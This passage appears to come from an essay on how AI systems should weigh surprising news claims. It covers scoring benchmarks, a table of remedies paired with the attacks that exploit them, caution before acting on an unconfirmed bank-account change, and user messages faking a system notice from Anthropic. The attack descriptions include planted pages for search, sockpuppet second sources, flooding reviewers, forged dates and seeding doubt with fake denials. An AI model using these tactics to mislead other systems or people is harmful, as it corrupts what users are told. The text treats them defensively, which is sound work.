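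A single average score can still mislead. If only 5 per cent of surprising claims are true, the system that denies everything averages 0.048, close to the better score of 0.04, even though it misses every true surprise. Researchers should therefore publish separate scores for true and false surprises so that users can weight them by the harm each kind of error does.

Existing benchmarks have parts of this design. In 2026, Wang and colleagues measured both errors, but not on breaking news. Suzgun and colleagues used fresh news, but their tests couldn't measure needless rejection. Combining the two would come close to the full design.

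### Whether openness invites manipulation

Some of the remedies give attackers an opening by making a system more likely to accept surprising information.

| Remedy | How an attacker could exploit it | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Search before denying | Plant a page for the search to find | A single source supports only an unconfirmed mention |
| Neither confirm nor deny | Keep a system neutral about an absurd hoax | The reply includes how improbable the claim is |
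| Let dates count | Put today's date on a forgery so that older pages lose their say | New pages get no extra trust for being new |
| Hold and label | Flood the queue with strange inputs | The software groups similar inputs and caps each source |
| Second source | Run several websites | Sites that share text, owners or mistakes count as one |
| Direct checking | Prove a slightly different statement | A person reads the statement and its assumptions |

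The second-source rule is the most vulnerable to attack. A patient attacker can build two sites with different owners and styles, and a system may not discover the connection. Requiring at least one source to have had a record of its own well before the story makes the attack harder, but not impossible.

Flooding is a problem mainly for human reviewers. Searching for 1,000 invented stories costs about $10, but reviewing them at two minutes each takes 33 hours. Grouping similar stories won't work if an attacker can make every story look different, so reviewers should start with the reports that would matter most if true.

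Believing a claim is also separate from acting on it. If an agent reads that a supplier has changed its bank account, it can report the change as unconfirmed and still refuse to send money to the new account. If a wrong payment would do 99 times as much harm as a delayed one, then under the earlier rule for acting on a report, the agent should pay only if the claim is more than 99 per cent likely to be true. Phoning the supplier to check requires far less evidence.

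How much an AI system should trust information also depends on where it appears. A user could add a false notice to their own message, in the style of the one about export controls, and claim that it came from Anthropic. Anthropic warns Claude about this and tells it to treat such text with caution. The real notice deserves belief because it is in the system prompt, where users of the app can't write.

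Some attackers mainly want to create doubt about true reports. They succeed if they plant ten pages denying that a massacre took place and a cautious system replies that reports conflict. The system should apply Bayes' rule to denials as well as to reports. If a site would deny the massacre whether or not it happened, its denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the system's estimate of the probability that the massacre happened.

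Strict filters also invite manipulation. Someone who wanted to suppress a true story could post bad copies of it on dozens of junk websites until a filter for coordinated text discarded the original too. A government could benefit from a filter that rejected the first reports of its misconduct as too unusual. Attackers can exploit any predictable error, and a system that judges reports mainly by how unusual they are rejects true reports as predictably as it accepts false ones.
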